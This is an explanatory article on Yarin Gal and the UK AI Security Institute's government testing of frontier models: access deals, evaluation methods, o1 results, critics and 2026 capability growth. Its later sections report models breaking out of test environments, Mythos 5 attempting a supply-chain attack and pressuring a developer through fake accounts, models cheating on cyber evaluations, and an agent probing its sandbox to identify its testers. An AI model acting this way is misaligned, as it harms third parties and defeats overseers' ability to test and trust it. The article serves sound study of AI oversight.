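# Yarin Gal and the case for government testing of frontier AI models

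## 2023: Gal joins the government, and the reasons given for state testing

Yarin Gal is a professor of machine learning at the University of Oxford. In September 2023 he became the first research director of what is now the AI Security Institute, a British government team that tests the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities. Gal's colleagues there made most of the case for having government staff run these tests, instead of leaving them to the companies that build the models or to private auditors.

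Gal runs the Oxford Applied and Theoretical Machine Learning group (OATML). According to the University of Oxford's *Yarin Gal* profile, he contributed substantially to early work on Bayesian deep learning, a family of methods for estimating how uncertain an AI system's output is. In June 2024 the group released a method of this kind for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model that is inventing an answer tends to invent a different one each time, so the method compares the meanings of several answers to the same question. It ignores differences in wording, so "1912" and "in the year 1912" count as the same answer. If the meanings vary widely, the model is probably making things up. Co-author Sebastian Farquhar explained in *AI ‘hallucination’ research led by Yarin Gal and team appears in Nature*, an article from Gal's Oxford college, Christ Church, that the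 method does not catch mistakes a model makes every time. He thought the most dangerous failures would be of that "confident and systematic" sort.

The government's tests instead target *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are their *developers*. An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Here it mostly means a test for dangerous abilities. For instance, testers might give a model hacking exercises or check how much it could help someone with risky biology.

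To build a team that could do this, the UK government created a taskforce in 2023 inside its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, chaired the taskforce, which had £100 million in initial funding. It took the name Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September and published its first progress report the same day (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). In November it became the AI Safety Institute, which changed its name to the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

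The progress report also announced Gal's appointment, which allowed him to keep his Oxford post. Hogarth, who wrote the report, said that in June 2023 only one of the department's roughly 1,500 civil servants was a frontier AI researcher. This was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years of experience in the field and had paused a PhD to take the job. Eleven weeks later Hogarth counted more than 50 years of collective experience on the team. Summed years are an odd measure of what a team can do (Hogarth wrote "if this is our metric"). The Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) records Hogarth telling the House of Lords committee on 12 September that the Taskforce had ten people with real frontier expertise, which works out at about five years each. Hogarth said hiring more would be hard because private companies were offering the same people ten times the money.

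### What Gal has said

No statement from Gal accompanied his appointment. Christ Church's *Professor Yarin Gal appointed Research Director of UK AI taskforce* repeated the Taskforce's argument for neutral testing but did not quote him on it. He was also not a witness at the Lords hearing five days later, where Hogarth spoke for the team.

Gal's most direct remark about working for the government is a recruitment line on the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page. He describes the institute as "at the centre of the action where true impact can be made", and adds that the opportunities are exciting and arriving fast. The remark is undated, but he calls the institute AISI, so it presumably comes from after November 2023. In it he discusses where a researcher can make a difference, but not whether governments should test AI models.

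The June 2024 Christ Church article comes closer to giving a reason. It links Gal's Oxford research to his government job and quotes him on the motive for both, "an urgent need" for studies that would assess and reduce the new dangers of generative AI. Gal also spoke at events on related subjects around this time, though only the listings survive. The AI Security Forum's *Workshops* programme lists him as the host of a session for the institute called "Questions & Directions in Frontier Model Security", and Oxford Talks' *Yarin Gal* page lists him as a speaker at a meeting of technical AI governance researchers on 16 October 2024.

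In August 2025 Gal commented on a study of open-weight models by Oxford, the non-profit lab EleutherAI and the institute. Developers of these models publish the *model weights*, the learned numbers that make up a model, so that anyone can download and alter them. The team removed the 8 to 9% of the training data most likely to teach a model about biological threats. The filtered model resisted attempts to restore that knowledge through further training on up to 25,000 papers on the subject. In Christ Church's *Open-Source AI Safety* (2025), Gal discussed how to build safer models, without mentioning government. He called protecting open-weight models "a remaining massive challenge" and the study a significant step.

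On 7 December 2025, Gal gave the first invited talk, *Hallucinations, jailbreaks, and beyond* (2025), at a workshop on bringing machine learning research and regulation closer together, held at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. (A jailbreak is a trick for getting a model to ignore its safety rules.) There is no abstract or transcript of the talk, or of an Oxford lecture of the same name in ELLIS Oxford's *Deep Dive Advanced Lecture* listing, so what he said about government, if anything, is unknown. The workshop's setting suggests he may have discussed it. The topics in RegML's *Call for Papers* (2025) included independent third-party audits and the compliance checks in the EU's AI Act. The second invited talk was *Technical safeguards from epistemically cautious AI* (2025) by Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award winner who also sat on the Taskforce's advisory board. *Yarin Gal invited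 talk* (2026), given in July 2026 at a workshop on uncertainty in AI agents, has no descriptive title.

Gal most recently took a public position on policy in October 2026, when he signed *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026) under his Oxford affiliation, as one of 420 signatories. AI models had by then broken out of their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. The signatories want models with strong hacking abilities kept off the internet by default. They also want compulsory reporting of containment failures, and a new international body, set up in consultation with governments, to record those failures and standardise good practice. The first demand applies to organisations that test such models as well as those that build them, so as worded it covers the institute. The letter does not include a call for governments to employ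 their own testers.

This record is thin for someone who held the post, and it contains no interview, article or evidence to Parliament in which Gal argues that the state should test AI models.

Gal is no longer a research director at the AI Security Institute. On his University of Oxford homepage, he calls himself an "Expert Advisor" to the institute and "formerly a Research Director", and says he founded the team that works on safeguards, the protections meant to stop people misusing a model. In mid-2026 the careers page and the *Yarin Gal* staff page on the institute's website still gave him the old title, but its *About* page did not list him among the leaders. Gal's homepage is the better source, and its description dates from February 2025 or later, since it uses the name the institute adopted that month. It is less clear when he stepped down. About a year after Hogarth's arrival, Hogarth,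 writing for the AI Security Institute, still named him as one of three research directors.

### The Taskforce's argument

The progress report gives the reasoning behind Gal's appointment in only a few sentences. The Frontier AI Taskforce argued that a model approaching human skill at writing software could make cyberattacks easier, and that one that gets better at modelling biology could do the same for biological attacks. It hedged these claims with "may" and "could", which was fair in 2023. To show the peers what was at stake, Hogarth cited WannaCry, a ransomware attack that did £90 million of damage and shut down processes at more than 80 National Health Service trusts. That attack did not involve AI, so it illustrates how much damage a bad cyberattack can do, but not how likely AI makes one.

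The Taskforce then said that managing such risks takes technical evaluations. Hogarth explained to the Communications and Digital Committee why this is specialist work. To find out how much a model would help a hacker, an evaluator must be able to fine-tune it, meaning train it further for a particular purpose, and understand the limits of its abilities. Typing in questions as an ordinary user does would probably understate what a determined attacker could get out of it. Ben Brooks, who spoke for the developer Stability AI at the same hearing and disagreed with Hogarth about much else, agreed that methods for evaluating models were "very underdeveloped".

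Gal himself has endorsed the argument up to about this point, saying that generative AI brings emerging risks and that research to measure them is urgent.

The Taskforce wrote that a neutral third party has to develop the evaluations, because "otherwise we risk AI companies marking their own homework", a line British officials have repeated ever since. Hogarth was careful not to accuse anyone of cheating. He told the peers that OpenAI had made an "earnest" effort when it published its safety testing of GPT-4, then its newest model, and that DeepMind had done similar work for its protein-folding system AlphaFold. He objected to the arrangement. Even a well-intentioned company has a conflict of interest when it has spent heavily on a model, wants to sell it, and also decides which tests to run and what counts as a pass.

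The last step in the argument is that the neutral tester should be employed by the government. The progress report mostly takes this for granted. Hogarth quoted Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who had said that May that there was "no one in the government who could get it right", and replied that this had to change. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the UK government's founding document for the institute, argues more explicitly that governments need to "develop their own sophisticated technical and sociotechnical expertise" before they can act responsibly in such a new and fast-moving field.

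Hogarth's historical precedent was the Warnock report, the British inquiry that led to the 1990 law on fertility treatment and embryo research. He said the country had handled that technology well because it had real public-sector capacity, but by his own account much of that capability sat in universities. Baroness Harding, a member of the committee, also reminded him that Mary Warnock, the philosopher who gave the report its name, was not a biologist. The precedent only partly fits, because it shows the value of expertise outside the companies but not that the experts have to be government employees.

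Gal's only endorsement of these later steps is that he took the job. He has not said in public that developers are marking their own homework, that the tester must be neutral, or that the state needs its own testers. The proposal in the October 2026 letter comes closest, since it would require companies to report their containment failures to an outside body, but that concerns disclosure after an accident. Taking a job is weak evidence of what someone believes about it. A researcher might join for access to unreleased models or for the colleagues, and Gal's recruitment line mentions impact and opportunity.

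### Does a neutral tester have to be the government?

Neutrality alone does not get the argument to a government team, and the Taskforce's own partnerships make this plain. One of the partners it announced in September 2023 was ARC Evals, a non-profit that had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before their release. ARC Evals looked for the ability to copy itself and get by without human help, which is just the sort of dangerous ability the Taskforce had in mind. So a third party existed, it was doing the work, and it was not a government. (Whether private auditors could do the whole job is a live question in 2026.)

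Governments aren't automatically neutral either. Hogarth had invested in some of the companies whose models the Taskforce might test. He told the Communications and Digital Committee that he and the department's top official went through every investment and agreed which ones he had to sell. They seem to have handled the conflict of interest properly, but it did need handling. Governments also want a thriving AI industry, and a tester who answers to ministers could come under pressure to protect it. The last step in the argument for state testing therefore needs a reason other than neutrality.

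One possible reason for state testing is democratic legitimacy. Jade Leung left OpenAI in October 2023 to become the institute's chief technology officer, and a year later the TIME journalist Billy Perrigo reported why. Leung wanted "a public interest body that is genuinely representing people" to decide how AI is governed, and said those decisions had to be made outside the companies. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who created the institute, made the same argument in an interview for The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). He said companies should not mark their own homework, and "that is the job of democratic institutions".

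This answers the ARC Evals objection, because ministers are accountable to Parliament for the Taskforce and its successor but not for a non-profit, which nobody elects. But Leung was talking about decisions, and a test is only an input to a decision. A government could let private laboratories run the tests and still decide for itself what to do about the results. Marta Granados Hernández pointed out in a 2026 article for the think tank CEPA that the institute cannot impose decisions on companies at all. Legitimacy is therefore a stronger reason for public control over what happens to a dangerous model than for having public employees run the tests.

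Baroness Harding also noted that the Taskforce's advisory board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society, which raised doubt about how representative the Taskforce was. Hogarth answered that the board included a practising family doctor, that more members would follow, and that national security had to come first because the danger there was more urgent. His answer was reasonable for a team eleven weeks old, but it suggests that "genuinely representing people" was more an aim than a description of the Taskforce at the time.

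The other possible reason for government testing is secret information. A government knows things about weapons programmes and hostile hackers that it will not share with a company, and a tester who knows them can ask better questions. In the CEPA article, Granados Hernández writes that national institutes have security information the developers lack. People sometimes credit this argument to Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, because it comes right after a quotation in which he calls third-party testing "a really important part of the AI ecosystem".

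Hogarth had made much the same case in 2023. He told the peers that companies had until then been working out the national security implications of their models without access to the people in the British state who had spent their careers on cyber and biological attacks. The Taskforce, he said, would bring the two groups together. Its advisory board already included both Bengio and Anne Keast-Butler, the head of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ.

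This is the better of the two replies, since a private auditor cannot easily make up for not having the information. A government could give outsiders security clearance, but it would still need its own staff who understood both the secrets and the models well enough to decide what the outsiders should see. However, the reply applies mainly to attacks that intelligence agencies study. It gives little reason for a government to test, say, whether a model gives bad medical advice.

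Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, raised two concerns about the Taskforce at the same hearing. He asked why the team was not in the Ministry of Defence if its purpose was security, and noted that the American equivalent was a defence taskforce under the deputy secretary of defense. He also said that a central group of specialists is good at absorbing new technology quickly but tends to struggle to spread that knowledge through the rest of the organisation. Lawrence still supported the Taskforce. If he is right about central groups, though, a government could hire excellent testers and still have departments that don't know what to do with the results.

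A more modest defence of in-house expertise is that somebody in government has to be able to understand the evidence. Ududec (2024), in *Update from UK Gov's AI Safety Institute*, wrote of governments having the capabilities to "empirically understand and respond to risks". Cozmin Ududec worked at the institute, so he was not a neutral source, but the point holds even if private firms do all the testing, because an official who has never run an evaluation will find it hard to tell a careful one from a sloppy one. This doesn't settle how many such people the state needs, or whether they should test every new frontier model themselves.

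Geoffrey Irving, who had led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, joined the institute as a research director in April 2024 and, unlike Gal, wrote down the reasons. In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving gave two main ones: AI safety work was moving too slowly compared with AI itself, and too few senior technical people were helping society coordinate on reducing the risks. Irving was also personally uneasy that safety research inside a developer speeds up AI progress in general.

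Irving's reasoning does not include the homework argument. Like Hogarth, he thought that most people at the developers "mean well", but he drew a different lesson. He thought that market forces push every company to favour speed over caution, and that governments can help them all slow down together. Even a neutral auditor can't do that, so if coordination is the goal, the institute's place in government matters more than its independence from the developers.

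Two years later, Irving gave a more complicated account in *Reflections on AISI* (2026), written while leaving the job. Irving said that the original reasons still held. As an example of work that only a government insider gets to do, Irving described checking, within days of arriving, the technical wording of the safety commitments that companies would sign at the 2024 summit in Seoul. But Irving also admitted to having underrated independent research, after years of assuming that most of the important safety work had to happen inside a developer. Irving concluded that some of the institute's work was good because it came from the government, and some simply because a talented independent group had done it. Irving was leaving, for family reasons, to start a non-profit research organisation in California, and planned to remain an adviser to the institute.

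## 2024 to 2025: the institute tests models with the developers' consent

### The bargain over access

No British law obliged developers to show the institute their unreleased models, so the government had to ask for access. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), Sunak did so in May 2023, when the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic came to Downing Street. Each agreed to let officials test new models before release. In June Sunak announced that the companies would give "early or priority access" for research and safety.

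Nobody had settled what access to the models meant. Officials might get the model weights and run them on secure government computers, where they could ask about classified subjects, or they might get a link to a model on the company's own machines, where the company could watch. The government asked for the weights, and the developers refused. Weights are their most valuable property, and a company that gave them to one government would find it hard to refuse the next. Officials then realized they could run their planned tests through a chat interface. They dropped the request and privately admitted that it had been a mistake.

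It may have been a tactical mistake, but evaluators did need more than a chat window. Hogarth had told the Lords that an evaluator must be able to fine-tune a model. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written after about a year of testing, the AI Security Institute asks for fine-tuning access, the ability to switch safeguards off, and a version of the model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. A developer can provide all of this on its own computers without handing over the weights.

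Because the tests ran on the developers' computers, some researchers worried that a company could watch them and might adjust its model to hide unsafe behaviour and pass. Under a compromise described by TIME, the developers would keep no logs of the institute's tests and would not make individual testers identify themselves. In return, the testers would not type classified information into the models. The institute still had to trust the companies not to keep logs, since that is hard to check from outside.

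Testers got round the ban on classified material by asking harmless questions that needed the same skills. Irving, by then the institute's chief scientist, gave the example of asking about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one. He said a model that can design advanced experiments for the harmless virus can also do so for the dangerous one. This method works well for testing general laboratory skill but less well for any step specific to the dangerous virus, and the institute wrote that such substitute questions need careful checking with specialists. The method also weakens the argument that government testers are better because they know secrets, because they could use those secrets to choose a harmless question but could not include them in it.

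The promise became more formal at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. Pinsent Masons' *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit* lists Meta, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Mistral AI among the companies that agreed to testing by government agencies before and after release. The agreement was still voluntary, and within months companies wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if the institute found a fault. Digital Watch's *Major tech companies urging UK to expedite AI safety tests* reports Hogarth's reply that the companies had agreed to testing before release and the institute was "putting that into practice". China Daily, citing the Financial Times, reported that the companies had no legal obligation to change or delay a product because of the results.

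Politico then reported that only Google DeepMind had given the institute access before release, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had given none. Anthropic had launched Claude 3, its most powerful model, without leaving the institute time to test it. The AI Safety Newsletter quotes Clark calling pre-release testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

Access improved, and by January 2025 the institute had tested at least three frontier models before their launch: Google's Gemini Ultra, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. TIME presented the Gemini Ultra test as previously unreported, though Digital Watch had named the model a year earlier. Two people with knowledge of that test told TIME that it found no significant new risks.

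### What the testers could do

The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (May 2024) put the number of technical researchers at more than 30, up from one in June 2023. The same month, the institute published its first results, on five public models that it declined to name. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reported that several models answered chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with PhDs. None could carry out long, complex tasks without human supervision, and simple tricks got past the safeguards of all five.

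By November 2024 the institute had tested 16 models, according to *Our First Year*, by Oliver Ilott, then the institute's director, and Leung. The institute had also released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, for anyone to use, and some leading developers had adopted it.

The quickest kind of test is an automated question set. Software sends a model hundreds of questions, and a second model grades the answers using a marking guide written by experts. This covers a wide range of material in a few days. But people don't use chatbots this way, and the institute warned against drawing strong conclusions from these scores alone.

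Agent tasks show whether a model can do something, not only describe it. The testers give the model tools, such as a command line, and a goal that takes several steps. Many of these tasks are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a practice computer and find a hidden string of text. Scoring is unambiguous because the model either produces the string or doesn't. However, solving a puzzle with a known solution is not equivalent to carrying out a real attack.

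In expert probing, usually called red teaming, specialists interact with the model directly. They may follow a set scenario, such as the steps of a particular crime, or start from a broad goal like "make a lot of money" and see how far the model gets. They can notice things that nobody thought to write a question about. Red teaming takes a lot of staff time, and the institute usually ran each scenario only once, so a result could be a fluke.

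Human uplift studies come closest to measuring what a security service would want to know. Researchers compare people who have an AI model with people who have only existing tools, such as internet search, to see how much better the first group does. The tasks have to be harmless substitutes for dangerous ones, and the studies are too slow to run on every topic.

The AI Security Institute planned to start with automated tests, which take one to two weeks including checks and reporting. A worrying result would lead to one or two weeks of closer testing by hand, and a very worrying one to several weeks more. If the automated tests miss a danger, the manual work never happens, and the institute listed this as an unsolved problem. The full sequence could also take well over a month, which is a long time for a company with a launch date. To save time, staff wrote down their methods and the form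 of their conclusions before a model arrived, which also makes it harder to pick out the most striking results afterwards.

### The test of o1

Raconteur's *Inside the UK’s AI Security Institute* found that the institute had published performance tests of only two named models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024. Before the launch, the institute and its American counterpart had tested the model for a limited period and given OpenAI their findings.

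The two institutes mostly tested o1 as an agent (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). At each step, the model received the task and a record of what it had done so far, and replied with a command. The testers' software ran the command on an isolated virtual computer and showed the model the result. This continued until the model succeeded or ran out of steps. Staff first practised on separate tasks to fix faulty prompts and software before the main run.

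The British hacking suite had 47 challenges. The institute had commissioned or written 32 of them privately, which made it less likely that o1 had seen the answers in training. Experts rated each challenge by the skill a person would need to solve it. "Apprentice" meant one to three years of professional cybersecurity experience.

| Test | Run by | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges | US | 45% | 35% |
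| Hacking, technical non-expert level | UK | 79% | 90% |
| Hacking, apprentice level | UK | 36% | 46% |
| Software engineering | UK | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning | UK | 57% | 58% |
| Improving machine learning models | US | 48% | 49% |

In the hacking figures, a challenge counts as solved if the model solved it at least once in ten tries. The last row is an average score, where 100% matches the best human result.

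Apart from three cryptography challenges that only o1 solved, the results give little evidence that it was more dangerous than models already on sale. But some of its low scores may reflect the unfinished version the institutes received, which had trouble using tools and formatting its output. Staff wrote workarounds and warned that a better-tuned version might score higher.

The scores are also imprecise. The technical report gives o1's apprentice-level score as both 46% and 36%. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, the public summary from the American standards agency that housed the US institute, gives 36%, which is probably right, since 46% was the score of the comparison model, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A month earlier, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* had given that model 36% on a suite with the same number of public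 and private challenges. Only 13 tasks were at apprentice level, so solving one more adds nearly eight percentage points.

The institutes acknowledged that they had tried only one basic agent design, and the British team said it could not estimate the upper limit of what o1 could do. Only two of the British team's hacking tasks were at expert level, and none were at the level of a state's hackers. This left few tasks hard enough to measure later models, which began completing expert-level tasks in 2025, according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

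The British institute published none of its biology results, but the American institute published its own. Staff from the National Security Agency also helped the American institute judge o1's hacking attempts. This is an example of the advantage Hogarth had claimed for government testing, since few private auditors could get that agency's help.

### What the critics said

Ilott and Leung insisted that the tests were not "government safety certificates". Irving told TIME that this was because the science was not strong enough to "confidently rule out all risks". A test can show that a danger exists, but it may also miss one because it is too short or too easy. Irving thought that some of the experiments needed for more confidence could happen only inside the developers, at least with the access the institute then had. The institute also lacked the expertise and equipment to study model weights.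 Irving said that if that changed, it would ask for the weights again, "more intensely".

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of AI, doubted that testing a model in isolation could establish that it was safe. Its *Safety first?* (2024) compares AI with medicines. A drug regulator knows roughly who will take a drug and for what, but a general-purpose model can end up inside thousands of products, and its effects depend on the people using them. The public may also get a different version from the one the testers saw, a risk the researchers called "bait-and-switch". They wanted the AI Safety Institute to work with the regulators of particular industries, and to have legal powers to demand access to models and block their release.

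The AI Safety Institute conceded much of the first point. In a blog post that Computer Weekly quoted, it said it was "acutely aware" that models might behave differently in use, and that it had begun studying their direct effects on users. Hogarth wrote the same month that many risks come from how people deploy a model. The criticism matters most for uses like medical advice or hiring, where much of the harm depends on the setting. When the risk is help with weapons or hacking, it is worth knowing what the model can do, whatever product it ends up in. The warning about different versions still applies there, because safeguards can change between test and launch.

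The Ada Lovelace Institute went further and said that testing is "only meaningful" with the power to keep a model off the market. This seems too strong, because a government that learns what models can do can prepare its hospitals and cyber defences without banning anything. Ilott and Leung defended the tests as a way to help governments decide "if, when and how to intervene". But in 2024 the British government had few legal means of intervening against a developer, so the critics were partly right.

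Relying on consent also gave the institute a reason to keep the companies happy. "We want to preserve our relationships with labs," Irving told TIME, adding that this was hard to avoid in a voluntary system. Outsiders could not easily check whether anyone had softened a finding as a result, because so much stayed private.

Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs* reported that in May 2024 a committee of MPs asked the government which models the institute had tested, what it had found, whether developers had changed anything as a result, and who had refused access. According to Whittaker's *Governance of AI*, a summary for the law firm Burges Salmon, the government replied that many of the details were commercially sensitive and it could not publish them. Secrecy is easier to defend for biology results, which might help an attacker, than for the name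 of a company that refused a test it had publicly agreed to.

### How independent was the testing?

The institute had the most freedom in designing the tests. It chose which risks to look for, wrote many of its own tasks and kept them secret from the developers. But it adapted just over half of the task families in its software and reasoning tests from METR, the non-profit formerly called ARC Evals. It also wanted developers to share their own test results and advice on how to get the best performance from a model. Such help makes a test more accurate, but a tester who relies on it has to trust the company to be candid.

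The developers decided whether the institute saw a model before release, which version it saw and for how long. The institute briefly tested a version of o1 that had known faults and did not have all of its final safeguards.

The developers also decided what to do about the results. Before Anthropic launched the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, the two institutes told it that testers could routinely get past the safeguards they had tried. NIST's summary does not mention any change in response. There is better evidence from 2025 that the testing led to changes. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits the British institute and CAISI, the renamed American institute, with finding weaknesses that helped the company improve the protections on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. This is Anthropic's own account, and it concerns flaws that the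 company wanted to fix anyway. Neither of the two published joint evaluations contains a finding that a model should not go on sale, which would be a much harder test of the arrangement.

Other voluntary promises were also proving hard to enforce. Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* that 60 lawmakers had accused the company in August 2025 of breaking commitments it made around the Seoul summit by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without key safety information. Ilott and Leung had written in 2024 that the government planned to give the institute a basis in law. But in *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2025 answer to a parliamentary question about compulsory testing, the minister Kanishka Narayan (2025) said that the institute had tested over 30 models and still described the work as "voluntary collaboration".

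## 2026: whether state testers can keep pace with the developers

Voluntary testing was routine by the end of 2025, but the models were improving faster than the institute had estimated. Whether state testers can keep up depends on how quickly they work, what staff and computing they can afford, how much developers show them, and whether their tests still measure what they are supposed to.

### Speed

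On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it kept from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The Star reports that the institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing, and that it published findings six days after the announcement. Testing may have started earlier, but this is still fast for a government body whose full testing procedure in 2024 could take well over a month.

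AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested it on a "cyber range", a simulated network for practising attacks. The attack takes 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over, and the institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. Nobody was defending the network, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The institute therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access.

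A newer version of the same model soon made part of this out of date. In April the model could not complete a second range, built around industrial control systems. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* records that by May the institute had the newer version, which completed that range in three of ten attempts and the first range in six.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) also had to revise its estimate of the general pace of progress. It measures the length of a hacking task by how long a human expert would need to complete it. In its December 2025 trends report, it said that the length of task models could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months, and called this an upper bound. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, though AISI could not tell whether they marked the start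 of a faster one. In November METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months for a set of mostly software tasks.

Suppose that task length keeps growing at one of these rates. The US government asks developers to allow thirty days for reviewing a new model, and a hard new test could plausibly take a year to build.

| Doubling time | Growth in a 30-day review | Growth in a year of test-building |
|---|---|---|
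| 8 months (institute, 2025) | 9% | 2.8 times |
| 4.7 months (institute, February 2026) | 16% | 5.9 times |
| 3.6 months (METR, November 2026) | 21% | 10 times |

A tester can cope with 21% growth, but tenfold growth is much harder, because a test started today would need tasks ten times longer than current models can manage to be at the right level when it is ready. These figures are not forecasts, and the institute and METR measure different tasks. But the institute was already running out of hard tasks in May. Only six tasks in its main hacking suite would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

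An accident slowed the work further. In July the institute gave AI agents internet access during a hacking test, to match what a real attacker would have. Anthropic's Mythos 5 then attempted a supply-chain attack, trying to slip harmful code into software that other people rely on. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) says that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve the code. The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests while it tightened internet controls and added live monitoring. It was not ready to resume most of its testing until around 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Some work continued in the meantime, including a simulation study of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra published on 28 September.

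### Staff and money

The institute is well funded for a government tester. The Star reported in May 2026 that it had £360 million (about $480 million) in government backing and roughly 100 staff. CAISI, its American counterpart, was due to receive about $10 million for the year. The British figure is given without a time period, so the two are not directly comparable, but even spread over ten years it would be nearly five times CAISI's annual budget.

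The institute has little money compared with the developers. Apart from senior leaders, its staff can earn at most £145,000 (about $195,000), and many of them turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. The gap is at least ten to one, much as Hogarth described it in 2023. The institute has still kept hiring good people, though some of them call the job a government "tour of duty", which implies that they will leave again.

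Some senior people have already left AISI, including Gal and Irving. Irving did not leave in frustration, and wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that friction with the rest of government had lessened because good results had earned the team more freedom. Adam Beaumont, formerly of GCHQ, was interim director in May, but Henry de Zoete held the post by November.

CAISI has had a harder time. Collin Burns lasted four days as its head before the administration pushed him out over his ties to Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. His successor, Chris Fall, took over in late April 2026 and resigned after about three months. An official told Axios that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary (*Scoop*). The director of NIST, who had started that job weeks earlier, then became acting head. This much turnover at the top makes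 it difficult to plan a year of test-building.

Testing is also getting more expensive. Models read and write text in *tokens*, pieces of roughly a word or less, and a test costs more the more tokens it uses. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compared the time a task takes a human with the fewest tokens any AI agent had needed to solve it. The number of tokens rose in proportion to the human time raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1.0, so a task ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. If the longest tasks agents could solve became ten times longer in a year, the cost of testing at that limit would grow nearly as fast, though falling prices per token would offset some of the increase.

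Testing also has costs besides computing. Chris Canal, who runs the private testing company EquiStamp, told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) about a request for a harder hacking test based on unpublished flaws. He said that to build it responsibly, his company would have to buy such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

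### Access

Anthropic showed Mythos Preview to a foreign government even though it would not release the model to the public, which is about the best a voluntary system can offer. But The Star also reports that developers do not tell the institute's researchers how they train their top models. This makes it harder to check whether a model was trained on tasks similar to those in the tests, or whether the developer taught it to behave well in situations that look like tests.

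Some outside testers describe much tighter conditions, telling Axios that they now get a model for days instead of weeks before its release. They also said they often share one connection with other testers and soon hit its usage limits. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, blamed the voluntary arrangement with developers, under which testers "have to stay on their good side". Axios did not say that the institute was affected, and a government with intelligence agencies can probably get better terms than a small non-profit. Still, Irving had said much the same as Chan about the institute's own relations with developers.

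The American government asked for more time in June 2026, when an executive order called on companies to hand over new models for review 30 days before release, The Next Web reports. That would cover the institute's automated tests and a first round of closer manual testing, but perhaps not the extra weeks it wanted after a very worrying result. Compliance is also voluntary. A month before the order, the Commerce Department deleted a webpage about its testing agreement with Microsoft, Google and xAI without giving a reason.

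Even testing a model 30 days before release may be too late. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argued that a capable model with bad aims would do harm during training or in the developer's internal tests, before any outsider saw it. Something close to this happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test.

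### Whether the tests still work

Testers usually limit how many tokens a model can use on each task. Long tasks need the most tokens, so the limit cuts them off first, and a recorded failure may only mean that the model ran out of tokens. AISI found that the best models had an 80% success rate on hacking tasks of about two hours when limited to 2.5 million tokens per task, and on tasks of about 14 hours when limited to 50 million. Progress over the past year also looked about 60% faster with the higher limit, because newer models make better use of extra tokens.

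Extra computing doesn't help on every test. On HealthBench, a healthcare test, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. More computing seems to help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running the code it writes. Hacking is that kind of task, and a well-funded attacker would use more than 2.5 million tokens.

The institute knew that its limit understated what models could do, but kept it so that it could compare new models with old ones. It also kept the limit because, as AISI wrote in May, models succeeded so often without it that a task length could not be calculated. The longest task in the suite was then 12 hours, so the later 14-hour figure presumably involves some extrapolation. Only longer tasks would fix this properly, and those take time and money to build.

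Other errors overstate a model's abilities. In July AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that reaches the answer by a shortcut may get credit for a skill it does not have.

Testers also face the problem of *evaluation awareness*, in which a model recognises that it is being tested and may behave differently as a result. The clues that reveal a test can be hard to hide. In April 2026 the institute put an AI agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and took some steps to disguise where it was. The agent still worked out the institute's name, the identity of a staff member and a timeline of some of the institute's research.

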